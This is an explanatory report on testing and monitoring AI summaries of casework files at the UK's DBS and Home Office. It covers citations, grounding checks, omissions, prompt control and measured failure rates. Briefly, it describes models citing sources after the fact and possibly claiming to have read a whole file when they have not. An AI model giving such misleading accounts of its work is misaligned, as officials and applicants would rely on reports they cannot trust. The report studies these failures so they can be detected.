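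DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then about 140 real cases, which is roughly what the triage team receives in two or three working days. The tool is in "public beta", meaning staff use it on real cases while development continues. About 16 caseworkers are to use it for all their cases, around 1,200 a month in total, or 75 each. Illingworth found no published figure for its accuracy.

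DBS listed five risks, two of which Illingworth quotes. One is that the summary may contain "inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions", which DBS would address with citations, two kinds of automatic check, mandatory verification by a person, and quality assurance on a sample of cases. The other is that caseworkers may rely on the summary too much, for which DBS proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that DBS is answering over-reliance by telling people to rely on the tool less. This is a little harsh, because quality assurance could reveal over-reliance if the reviewers look for it. However, none of the remedies for over-reliance changes the summary itself. DBS rated its exposure to new technologies, including AI, as a red risk in both April 2025 and March 2026.

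### What a citation can prove

Suppose a summary states that a coach apologised at a disciplinary hearing and cites page 19 of the minutes. The citation saves the caseworker from searching for the page, but opening it shows her only that the page exists. She still has to read it to find out whether he apologised, and perhaps page 20 to see what he apologised for.

A citation's usefulness depends on how precisely it identifies the supporting passage. Readers can check a link to a highlighted sentence in seconds, but they will often not read through a long set of minutes when the link only opens the first page. A statement that draws on two documents needs a citation to each, or the reader will find support for only part of it.

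Citations can also make a text seem more credible than it is. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people found an answer more credible when it had more citations, whether or not the sources supported it. It also cites an evaluation of AI search tools in which only 51.5% of the cited statements were fully supported. This figure is not an estimate for DBS, because a tool that works from one case file has an easier task than a search engine, but it shows why an agency should measure how often its own citations support the statements they accompany.

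Researchers also distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one, which identifies the passage the model used. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a citation can be correct without being faithful. A model that already has the answer writes it first, then searches the passages and cites one that fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such a citation creates a misleading appearance of credibility.

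This matters less in a barring case than in general research, because a model is unlikely to have learned anything about a particular coach in training. It may still write that his club suspended him, because clubs usually do, and then find a letter that seems to support the statement. If the letter does support it, the official is no worse off, but she should not treat the citations as a record of how the model chose what to include.

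### What the automatic checks can prove

A *grounding check* automatically tests whether the text given to a model supports each statement in a summary. Amazon's version takes the source text, the question and the model's answer, and returns one score for grounding and another for relevance. It can block an answer that scores below a threshold the customer sets. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source states that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score.

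A high score is useful evidence that the model has not invented something, but the details of the test limit it in several ways:

- The check combines all the source texts it receives and evaluates them together. A statement may pass because one document supports it, although the summary cites another.
- It accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, perhaps 40 typed pages, so software has to check a longer file in pieces or check only selected passages.
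- Customers can choose between two versions. The stricter one lowers the score for any information the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the other accommodates answers that contain reasoning. For evidence the stricter one seems the better choice, because inferences are the official's job.

Neither score measures completeness. The grounding score falls when an answer contains information that isn't in the source, but not when the answer leaves something out, and AWS counts a whole answer as relevant if any part of it is. If a customer asks what a bank account costs, an answer that gives the monthly fee but not the transfer charges could pass both tests.

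DBS also uses what Amazon calls automated reasoning checks. DBS says these validate that each response "logically follows from the available evidence". Amazon describes a narrower check, which tests whether a text is consistent with rules in a document the customer uploads. Software turns those rules into formal logic. The reasoning is mathematical, but an AI model first has to translate ordinary English into the logic, and it can get that wrong.

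A "valid" result covers only what the rules capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The check might accept this if the rules have no way to express that a note is fake. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results depend on how well the customer defines the rules.

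The reasoning check can help with one kind of omission by reporting when a text is consistent with the rules but does not address all the relevant ones. If the rules require DBS to know whether someone works with children, the check might flag a summary that never mentions their job. It does not block the summary, so the agency has to decide what happens next.

### How a summary can pass with a page missing

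In an invented case, a swimming club refers a coach, Mr Price, who sent private messages to a 14-year-old swimmer. The last of the file's 34 pages is a handwritten letter in which his previous club reports that another child's parents had complained about the same thing and that he left before the club could investigate.

1. The software extracts text from the typed pages. It treats the letter as an image, and the captioning model describes it as "a handwritten letter on headed paper".
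2. The search looks for passages about what Mr Price did and how he explained it. The caption resembles neither, so the software does not pass it to the model that writes the summary.
3. The model writes that Mr Price sent friendly messages for two weeks, that he apologised, and that the club had received no earlier complaints about him.
4. Every citation opens on the right page. The minutes do record that *this* club had received no earlier complaints.
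5. The grounding check compares the summary with the passages from the search and finds support for everything.
6. The reasoning check applies its rules, none of which anticipates a letter from another club.

The caseworker now has an accurate account of what looks like an isolated lapse. DBS requires her to review the source material, so she should still reach page 34, but the summary gives her no reason to expect anything there. If she closes the case, the mistake may never be discovered. DBS reports that 99.94% of its closures were of the right quality, but a bad closure lowers that figure only if someone later finds the outcome was wrong.

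Illingworth pointed out that neither automatic check in the DBS design tests whether the search found the right passages. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) measured the effect of such failures. GPT-4o's answers included 58.1% of the essential points without a search and 56.4% with a search that missed the necessary evidence. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Completeness also fell when the search found the evidence but the answer did not cite it. Those models could use medical knowledge from their training, but a model has no such knowledge of Mr Price's previous club, so it cannot report the letter unless the software gives it the contents.

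A stricter threshold would not help, because a grounding check tests whether the source supports each sentence in the summary, and no sentence mentions the missing letter. To find it, a person or a program has to start from the file and compare it with the summary.

### Showing what the software processed

The most direct remedy is a coverage list, which shows every document in the file and what the software did with it. For Mr Price's file, it might look like this:

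| Document | Pages | Text extracted | Given to the writing model | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral form | 1–6 | Yes | All | Yes |
| Parent's complaint, with screenshots | 7–14 | Yes | Pages 7, 8 and 11 | Yes |
| Minutes of disciplinary hearing | 15–30 | Yes | Pages 16, 19 and 27 | Yes |
| Mr Price's statement | 31–33 | Yes | Page 31 | Yes |
| Handwritten letter, previous club | 34 | **No** | **None** | **No** |

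The list of pages in the file should show separately whether the software extracted each page's text, whether it passed that text to the model writing the summary, and whether the model used it. A single column headed "read" would hide pages that went through only some of these steps. The list should come from the software's processing log, because a model asked whether it has read the whole file may say yes even if it hasn't.

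DBS did not include a coverage list among its remedies for omissions, so an agency should treat the idea as a proposal to try on its own files. The list should be easy to build, because the software needs most of this information anyway. The main drawback is the demand on the reader's attention, since a file of 300 documents produces a long table, and a column of "yes" may reassure readers too much. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a model, Apertus, that answered a question correctly only after the researchers cut the evidence down to two relevant sentences. The experiment did not isolate the reason, but it shows that a model can have the right passage and still not use it properly.

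The summary should list at the top any pages that the software could not process. The agency can then forbid staff to close a case until someone has opened each of those pages. If many scans are poor, this will take up some of the time the tool was meant to save. The portal could reduce the problem by testing each file as it arrives and asking for a clearer copy if needed. DBS already tells people to have their statements, reports and minutes ready and to allow about an hour for a referral. Rejecting a poor copy may delay an urgent report, so the portal should accept it while asking for a better one.

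Software does not always detect its own errors. It may misread a name in a scan, or caption a photograph of a bruise as a shadow, and still record both pages as processed. Placing a small copy of each picture beside its caption takes almost no effort and lets the caseworker check the caption herself.

### Keeping the witnesses' words

For statements that could decide the case, a summary can quote the witness's exact words and give the speaker, date and page. Ordinary software can then compare each quotation with the page character by character and reject any that differs. This is a stricter test than a grounding score, and it prevents the model from changing "I think it was her" to "it was her".

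Quotations make the summary longer, and a person or a system still has to choose them. An exact quotation can mislead if the next sentence contradicts it, so the screen should show the surrounding lines. The comparison also does not prove who was speaking, and it will reject some genuine quotations where the scan is poor. A translated statement needs the original beside it. Quotation also helps little with evidence like the staff rota in the care worker's file, where the relevant fact is that a name is missing from the grid.

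Software can already check whether quotations in a summary match the text of the file, so this comparison needs no research. An agency could separately test whether quotations lead officials to better decisions by giving staff summaries of the same files with and without them.

### Evidence on both sides, contradictions and gaps

A two-sided template has separate fields for evidence for and against the allegation. This makes the model look for material it might otherwise drop, such as a short denial in a long complaint. The lawyers for the Kansas City market agencies wanted something similar from the officials who analysed evidence for the Secretary of Agriculture.

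At triage, the field for favourable evidence may be nearly empty whether or not the allegation is true, because most of the papers come from the employer and DBS asks the person for representations only once it is minded to bar. The template should therefore distinguish "the file contains no account from Mr Price" from "Mr Price offered no explanation", since a caseworker could reasonably hold only the second against him.

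Sorting the evidence requires judgement. Mr Price's apology could count against him, because it confirms the messages, or for him, because it may suggest a lower risk, so the template has to let a fact appear in both fields. It must also let a field stay empty, or the model may pad it with trivia until a strong case looks evenly balanced. Agencies should test this design on finished cases before relying on it, including cases where nearly all the evidence supports one side.

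A further field can list contradictions. If the parent dates the first message to 3 March and a screenshot shows 11 February, the summary can print both dates with their pages. It should not label the parent unreliable, because she may have discovered the messages late. Witnesses differ over many small details, so the field will produce false alarms, and a list of thirty discrepancies can make the important one easy to miss.

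A list of gaps works best when it is based on the questions the official has to answer. At DBS's first stage, for example, the official has to answer whether there is evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and whether the person has done, does or might do the kind of work that a bar would prohibit. If the processed pages don't answer one of these questions, the summary can say so, but it should not say that no such evidence exists, because the answer may be on a page the software could not process.

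### A second model that looks for missing facts

An agency can also have a second model search the file for facts missing from the summary. Of the designs aimed at omission, this one has some direct evidence, though it comes from medicine. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested did better when they first listed the facts in the source. The software that Lin and colleagues used on hospital notes found omissions that doctors confirmed.

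These results suggest a procedure in which the second model goes through the file one document at a time, without seeing the summary, and lists facts that could affect the decision. It then searches the summary for each fact and gives the caseworker a short list of those it could not find, with page numbers. The model does not need to be right every time, because the caseworker can open the page and dismiss a false alarm.

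The second model has to read the whole file, which takes more computing than checking a few passages, and every false alarm takes up a caseworker's time. If the agency limits the list to five items, the list may omit the important one. The two models may also share a weakness, especially if they use the same extracted text. Neither would find the letter about Mr Price if both received only its caption. A coverage list would expose that gap, so the two designs work best together.

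### Leaving out recommendations and judgements of credibility

A summary that ends with "recommend no further action" gives the caseworker a conclusion before she has looked at the evidence. A single word such as "minor", "unsubstantiated" or "credible" can do the same. A summary in which the parent "explains" and the coach "claims" makes the parent sound more believable. The prompt can prohibit verdicts and require the same plain verb for everyone, and software can search the output for banned words.

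Under this rule, the agency gives up help it may badly want in deciding what to read first. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has been developing a tool for notices of concern sent to its refugee office. According to HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the tool would turn each notice into structured fields and recommend which ones staff should review first, but it would not make decisions. HHS classified the tool as affecting safety.

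An agency that needs to rank cases by priority can do so in a separate step, with its own tests, and use the ratings only to move cases up the queue. The model that writes the summary should not receive the priority rating, because the summary may then favor facts that support the rating.

### A template, free text or an annotated index

A fixed template gives officials the same headings in the same order, so they soon notice an empty one. It also makes testing easier, because a reviewer can mark each field right or wrong. DBS already gives caseworkers a template for recording their decisions, and a summary could follow its questions.

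A model tends to fill every field in a template, so each field needs to accept "not found in the pages processed" as an answer. A template also reflects the cases its designers had in mind. The letter from the previous club might not fit any of the other fields, so the template needs one for other facts that could change the decision.

Free text shows how events connect better than a template does. A paragraph can explain that a complaint followed a dispute over pay, which a template would record in separate boxes. But free text also gives the model more room to choose what to emphasize, and a missing fact leaves no visible gap in a well-written paragraph. For most enforcement files, a template with a short chronology seems the best compromise. The chronology should cite a page for each event and avoid words such as "because" unless a witness used them.

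An annotated index lists every document with a line or two about each. An entry might read "letter from previous club, one page, handwritten, not processed". Anyone can detect a missing document by comparing the number of entries with the number of documents. But an entry can describe a document badly, for instance by calling a witness statement "background", and the official still has to work out what the file shows as a whole.

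The choice depends on the size of the file. The training cases in the DBS tests had at most 60 pages, and an index of such a file would often fit on one page. DBS caseworkers must review the evidence anyway, so an index would give them much of the benefit of a summary with less risk of settling their view in advance. For a fraud case of 5,000 pages, an index alone would be too long to help much. The agency could combine it with a short template and link each field to its source documents.

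### Who controls the prompt

An instruction to "summarise the safeguarding concerns" will produce a different document from an instruction to "summarise the evidence for and against each allegation". A 300-word limit will force out facts that a 600-word limit would keep. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides what officials see first in thousands of cases. If a manager told caseworkers to leave mitigating facts out of their briefings, lawyers would want to vet the instruction. The same instruction in a prompt deserves the same scrutiny, even if a developer regards it as a technical setting.

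The owner should be a named manager who answers for the enforcement decisions and has the authority to stop the tool. Developers can draft the prompt, but experienced caseworkers should check that it asks for the right facts, and a lawyer should compare it with what the statute requires officials to consider. Wording that sounds sensible can make summaries less accurate, as it did when Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, so each change to the prompt needs a test on real files before approval.

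Changing the prompt, the model, the search questions, the number of passages the search returns or the threshold for the grounding check can change what the official reads. AWS warns that the same answer can score differently in its two versions of the grounding check, and tells customers to retest their thresholds when they switch. The approval should cover all these settings, and the agency should give each approved set a version number that nobody can reuse.

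The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and has refused to disclose the prompt, according to the campaign group Open Rights Group. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) rebuilt the prompt as an experiment and ran it a hundred times to show how the output changed. Outsiders can learn something about such tools this way, but they cannot find out what officials have instructed the model to leave out.

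People may write their statements to suit a published prompt. This is a serious objection to publishing a prompt that lists signs of fraud, but a weak one if the prompt only sets out headings and asks for evidence on both sides, since knowing that gives people little except a reason to write more clearly.

Version control also requires a record for each case. The agency should keep the summary exactly as the official saw it, because running the same prompt again may produce different text. It should also keep the version number, the coverage list, the passages given to the model, and any corrections staff made. If someone discovers in March that version 12 of the prompt was leaving out handwritten letters, the agency can list every case that version 12 summarised and start by reopening those that staff closed at triage.

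## Measuring errors before and after launch

An agency with good records can reopen every case that a faulty version of its tool summarised, but only once someone has found the fault. The agency can look for errors before launch by running the tool on finished cases, and after launch by checking a sample of live ones. The Home Office has done both with its tool for summarising asylum interviews. Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in a 2024 pilot and failed 22% of those they checked after the launch in April 2026. It is hard to tell whether the tool got worse, because the two groups of reviewers defined failure differently.

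### Listing the facts before reading the summary

A test should use finished cases of the kind the agency has approved the tool for. Staff should draw them at random and include cases that the agency closed at triage. They can add a group of difficult files, with handwriting, photographs, translated statements or hundreds of pages, but they should report its results separately because a combined error rate would not be accurate for either group.

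Two experienced caseworkers then read each file, separately and without seeing the summary, and list the critical facts with their page numbers. For Ms Hale, the care worker accused of hurting a resident, the list would note that the rota shows her off duty, that the daughter was unsure whose voice she heard, and that Mr Field named Ms Hale the next morning. The two caseworkers compare lists, and a third settles any disagreement. The agency should record how often the first two disagreed, because nobody can expect a tool to include every critical fact if experts cannot agree on what those facts are.

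They need to do this first because a reviewer who begins with the summary will probably check only whether its sentences are true, and so approve a summary that leaves out the rota. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested also did better when they worked in this order.

This is slow work. If two caseworkers each need an hour per file, 140 files take 280 hours before anyone opens a summary. But the agency can reuse the lists whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

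### Scoring each kind of error separately

Reviewers find omissions by checking whether each fact on the list appears in the summary. They find unsupported statements by looking in the file for the source of each sentence in the summary.

Framing errors are harder to score because every sentence in a misleading summary may have a source in the file. One method is to give the summary to officials who have not seen the file, ask them what they would do next and why, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who have read only the file. If the first group thinks Ms Hale confessed and the second wants to see the sign-in records, the summary has misled its readers. The agency needs several people in each group, since two officials can disagree even when they have read the same papers.

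The agency also has to decide whether to count omitted facts or summaries with omissions. Counting summaries is more useful, because an official decides a whole case at a time. Suppose 100 files contain eight critical facts each, and the summaries leave out 24 of those 800 facts. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its tool captures 97% of critical facts, but if the 24 omissions fall in 20 different files, a fifth of the summaries lack something that could change the decision.

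Reviewers should then grade each error by what could happen if an official believed the summary. Some errors in a summary of Ms Hale's file might look like this:

| Error | Kind | Possible result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the rota | Omission | A ban on someone who may not have been there | Critical |
| Presents "I may have raised my voice to him sometimes" as an admission about that evening | Framing error | A ban based on a confession she never made | Critical |
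| States that she caused the bruise | Unsupported statement | A stronger case than any witness gave | Serious |
| Gives the deputy manager the wrong job title | Unsupported statement | None | Minor |

An agency that wants a single number for comparing two versions of its tool can give each grade a weight, say 100 for a critical error, 10 for a serious one and 1 for a minor one. These weights express a judgement about harm, so the manager who answers for the enforcement decisions should set them before seeing any results. The agency should still report critical errors separately, because under these weights a version that corrected 200 job titles but missed one more rota would get a better total.

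Reviewers should also note whether each error makes the case look stronger or weaker, because errors that make a case look weaker do more harm at triage.

### Repeat runs and matched files

A model can write a different summary each time it processes the same file. If it leaves out the rota in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, while ten runs have about an 89% chance of revealing it at least once. Repeat runs show how stable the output is, but they cannot replace more cases, because running 14 files ten times each produces 140 summaries of only 14 sets of evidence.

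To test for bias, the agency can copy a file, change only the person's sex or nationality, and compare the summaries, as Rickman did with London care records. Staff have to change every name, pronoun and title that reveals the original sex or nationality. They also need to generate several summaries of each version, because summaries of the same file will differ somewhat by chance. The agency should look for differences between the versions that are larger than the differences between summaries of the same version.

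Changing nationality works well in a licensing case, where nationality should not affect the evidence. In an asylum case it may change the evidence itself, because an account of arrest by one country's police makes no sense if the applicant comes from another. The agency could instead compare pairs of real interviews that are alike in length, language and type of claim, though no pair will match exactly.

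### How much a clean test proves

A test that finds no critical omissions does not show that the tool never makes them. Suppose the tool leaves out a critical fact in a share *p* of all cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is free of such an omission is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such cases are all free of one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

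(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean result would occur in fewer than one test in twenty.

Illingworth found no accuracy figure for the test of the barring referral tool on about 140 real cases. Even if that test showed no critical omissions, the true rate could still be 3/140, or about 2.1%. In a caseload of 1,200 a month, that would be about 26 cases a month, or about 300 a year.

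| Cases checked, with no critical omission | Highest likely rate | Cases a month, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 60 |
| 140 | 2.1% | 26 |
| 300 | 1% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The 26 cases are an upper limit, not an estimate. The true number might be two or none, and a caseworker who reads the file may catch the omission anyway. But the limit holds only under conditions that a real test may not meet.

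- **The cases must be a random sample.** If DBS tested the referrals that arrived over a few days, they may not resemble those of another month.
- **Reviewers must notice the omissions.** If they notice only half, the limit for 140 clean cases doubles to about 4.3%.
- **The limit covers the whole caseload, not each part of it.** If 14 of the 140 files included handwriting, a clean result is compatible with an omission in about 19% of handwritten files. (With so few cases, the shortcut 3/*n* gives a slightly high answer, and the full equation is better.)

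A single error also raises the limit more than people tend to expect. With one critical omission in 140 cases, the observed rate is 0.7%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3.4%.

An agency should therefore base the size of the test on the error rate it could accept. If it could accept a critical omission in one case in 1,000, it would need to review about 3,000 cases and find no critical omissions, which is more cases than most agencies could review before launch. An agency that can't review that many can accept a weaker assurance and restrict the tool to uses where an omission does less harm, or it can launch on a small scale and keep counting omissions.

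### The asylum pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is an unusual case of a government department publishing its results, including some unflattering ones. The tool summarises interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more.

The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024, in two decision-making units that the Home Office chose because they were available. In May and June, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it for comparison. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants recorded details of their own cases, 334 in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group.

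Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. These figures exclude the time that technical specialists spent checking the summaries. Some users saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript to find each point. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

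The survey after the first period drew 26 replies, a response rate of 43%. Of those who replied, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% would keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The second survey drew six replies, a response rate of 13%, and the Home Office excluded them from its analysis. It also interviewed 11 users.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the information in the summaries. Ministers and campaigners have both repeated this figure. It probably comes from the 26 survey replies, in which case it represents six people. Even if those who replied were typical of all users, the true share could be between about 11% and 42%.

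To test whether the tool affected decisions, the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group through its ordinary quality-assurance system. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and reviewers did not trace any of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

That conclusion covers only summaries that had passed the specialists' accuracy check before any decision-maker saw them. The specialists withdrew the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore compared decisions made with screened summaries against decisions made with none. It provides no evidence about how decision-makers would respond to the withdrawn 9%, which are the most likely to cause a bad decision.

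The comparison was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The evaluation does not give the number of decisions reviewed. Even if reviewers had examined all 429 logged cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about nine percentage points either way, assuming that about 80% of decisions held up in each group. A smaller sample would have widened that margin. Ordinary quality assurance may not have been very sensitive either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a report by the borders inspector on asylum casework listed limited quality assurance among the problems it found.

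The Home Office also checked for unequal results. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, but the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. In the interviews, nobody thought the summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people often do not notice such influence.

The evaluation discloses most of this, including that the units were not representative and that all the methods relied on self-reporting. It recommends fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and fully evaluating the tool after deployment.

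### What ministers said about monitoring

Nearly a year later, MPs began asking what the Home Office was doing about accuracy. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, answered most of their questions. In *Asylum*, a written answer of 24 March, Norris (2026) cited the 23-minute saving and described the summary tool as awaiting launch. Asked directly about error rates on 10 April, he repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

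On 21 April Norris wrote that "comprehensive monitoring" was in place. But a week later, after the summary tool had gone live on 27 April, he wrote that the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still "being set out". In the earlier answer he may have been referring to the department's other asylum tool, which searches and summarises information about conditions in applicants' home countries. That tool had been in full use since July 2025, with specialist testing and an inbox for reporting errors. Even so, the Home Office gave the summary tool to every caseworker before it had finished deciding how to monitor it.

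Another answer from the same month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, promised further evaluations of the summary tool "in due course". In late October the Home Office still said it had committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

Staff turnover makes the missing follow-up a bigger problem. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's account of the inspector's report, annual turnover among asylum decision-makers was 42.2% in the year or so to May 2025, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. Many of the people who tried the tool in 2024 had probably left before it launched, so the Home Office can learn little from their experience about how newer colleagues will use it.

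### Checks since the launch

Most of what the public knows about the live tool comes from Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026. The campaign group and two MPs spent six months gathering ministers' answers, letters and responses to freedom of information requests.

Between April and July, the Home Office's subject matter experts checked 203 summaries. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Reviewers may have flagged these without passing or failing them, since the Home Office sends anything that "fails or is flagged" to a second review, but the published figures do not confirm this. If all 19 were failures, the failure rate would be 32%. If reviewers never finished assessing them, leaving them out would give a rate of 45 out of 184, or 24%.

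The experts had completed second reviews of 56 summaries, and 30 failed, which Illingworth points out is more than half. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaign group's report, which gives the same 30 failures as 15% of the whole sample. Both figures are correct, but 15% is a better estimate of the overall failure rate because the 56 summaries were already suspect.

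The 22% is still worth keeping alongside the 15% because, as far as the published figures show, the second review re-examined only doubtful summaries. A second reviewer could pass a summary that a colleague had failed too harshly, but nobody rechecked the 139 passes for errors that the first reviewer had missed. The second review could therefore lower the failure rate but hardly raise it. The 26 summaries that did not fail the second time also suggest that experts often disagree about what counts as a failure, which is a good reason to have two of them list the facts at the start.

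If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate of failure at first review was probably between about 17% and 28%. The second-review figure gives a range of about 11% to 20%. The Home Office has not explained how it chose the summaries. Both figures are too high if staff picked cases that looked difficult, and too low if they picked short, simple transcripts.

Open Rights Group objects that the experts checked only 0.3% of summaries, a figure that assumes about 70,000 cases over four months. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the tool went live only at the end of April, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. But the share matters less than the number checked, because a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same precision for 5,000 summaries as for 70,000. A sample of that size is large enough to show that failures are common but much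 too small to compare groups of applicants, since a nationality that makes up 5% of cases would contribute only about ten summaries.

Caseworkers can also report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which, according to Illingworth, received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries in that time, a failure rate of 17% would mean 1,700 bad ones. Either caseworkers rarely notice the failures or they rarely report them, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how often the tool fails. Applicants might notice more of the failures, but they do not see the summaries.

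In June, before these results came out, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* called the oversight "internal and reactive" and described the inbox as the only mechanism. The group's later claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is overstated, because experts checked 203 of them. The group's complaint about the policy search tool is stronger. Norris wrote in April that specialists were still testing that tool, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

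### Why 22% and 9% are hard to compare

Open Rights Group describes the failure rates since launch as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 22%. The evaluation does not give the number of summaries behind the 9%, but if it was close to the 334 logged cases, the pilot's true rate was probably between 6% and 13%, which does not overlap with the range of 17% to 28% for the 22% rate.

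The two figures measure different things, however. In the pilot, technical specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or lacked information. Since the launch, subject matter experts have used a form with five criteria, only two of which can make a summary fail. According to the Home Office, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the expert finds it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores it two or less for consistency with the facts.

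Reviewers also score a third criterion, relevance, which is whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low score can't fail a summary. If an applicant describes two arrests and the summary mentions only the first, the summary may still be consistent with the transcript, and an expert may still find it useful for getting to know the case. It would then pass, although the second arrest might be the reason the applicant fled.

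This difference alone would tend to make the later failure rate lower than the pilot's, since missing information no longer counts as a failure by itself. But "not useful" is a broad test, and an expert might fail an accurate summary for being too long or badly organised. The reviewers, the mix of cases and perhaps the prompt were also different. The figures therefore cannot show whether the tool has become worse. Nor does the 22% measure the share of summaries that omit a critical fact, which may be higher or lower. The Home Office could estimate that share by publishing the relevance scores.

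A simpler comparison weakens the Home Office's position more. In the pilot, it judged flawed summaries unfit for decision-makers and withdrew them. Since the launch, its own experts have found flawed summaries at what is probably a double-digit rate, and nearly all summaries go to caseworkers without expert review. The Home Office replies that the tool only assists caseworkers, who must read all the evidence before they decide. This safeguard may be enough to protect applicants, but the pilot did not test it, because its decision-makers never received the flawed summaries.

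Figures for the whole asylum system cannot fill the gap. Open Rights Group calculates that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't support the claim that the tools speed up the system, but they don't show that the tools slow it down either. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer cases to decide. Appeals rose sharply over the same period, which could also have many causes.

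The Home Office plans no independent audit, saying the tools are still in early deployment. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but has not confirmed an inspection.

### A monitoring plan

An agency can avoid most of these uncertainties if it decides before launch what it will sample, how reviewers will mark it and what results would make it stop. The numbers below are illustrations for an agency with 1,200 cases a month. Each agency would need to adjust them to its own caseload and to the harm an error could do.

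Each month, software picks a random sample of 100 from all cases, so that no manager can choose them. Reviewers list the critical facts before they open the summary, as in the test before launch. If they find no critical omissions in a year's 1,200 cases, the true rate of such omissions is probably below 0.25%. A problem that began in November would hardly affect the annual figure, so the agency also has to look at each month separately.

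Each month, reviewers check 100 cases closed at triage in addition to the general sample, because wrongful closures rarely come to light otherwise. They should check soon enough for the agency to reopen a case while the evidence is fresh. Staff should keep the results separate from those of the general sample, because combining them would give closed cases too much weight in the overall error rate.

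**Reports from outside the samples.** A successful appeal, a complaint, a caseworker's report or criticism from a judge may point to a bad summary. In July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, a British judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a claim by a Moroccan woman and her child. It isn't known whether either asylum tool was involved. An agency should be able to find out from its records within a day whether a tool was involved, and then look for the same fault in similar cases.

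This much checking takes a lot of staff time. If one reviewer needs an hour per file, the two samples take 200 hours a month. If the tool saved 23 minutes per case, as in the asylum pilot, it would save 460 hours across 1,200 cases, and the checks would use up more than 40% of that. An agency could reasonably reduce the samples after some months of good results and increase them again after any change. If the tool is worth having only without checks, the agency should probably choose an index or a search tool instead.

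### Retesting after a change

A supplier can force an agency to change models. Open Rights Group says both Home Office asylum tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft service. In 2026, Microsoft published a retirement schedule that gave 1 October as the end date for the main GPT-4o versions, and it suggested GPT-5.1 as the replacement. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED called the model GPT-4 and quoted OpenAI as planning to retire it in January. It is unclear which model the Home Office uses now. Whichever it is, the results for the 203 summaries will not apply to the next model.

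Microsoft plans to retire the replacement, GPT-5.1, on 15 May 2027, seven and a half months after GPT-4o. An agency that relies on such a service should budget for retesting at least once a year. An open-weight model, which the agency can download and keep, gives it more control over the timing. The barring tool's main model is open-weight, but DBS runs it on Amazon's service and so still depends on Amazon to offer it.

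The agency should run the old and new versions on the same finished cases while it still has access to both, and compare the results file by file, because a lower total can hide new errors. Suppose the old version missed a critical fact in 12 of 300 files and the new one does so in only eight. If the old version handled six of those eight correctly, the new one has introduced six errors, and reviewers need to find out what those six files have in common.

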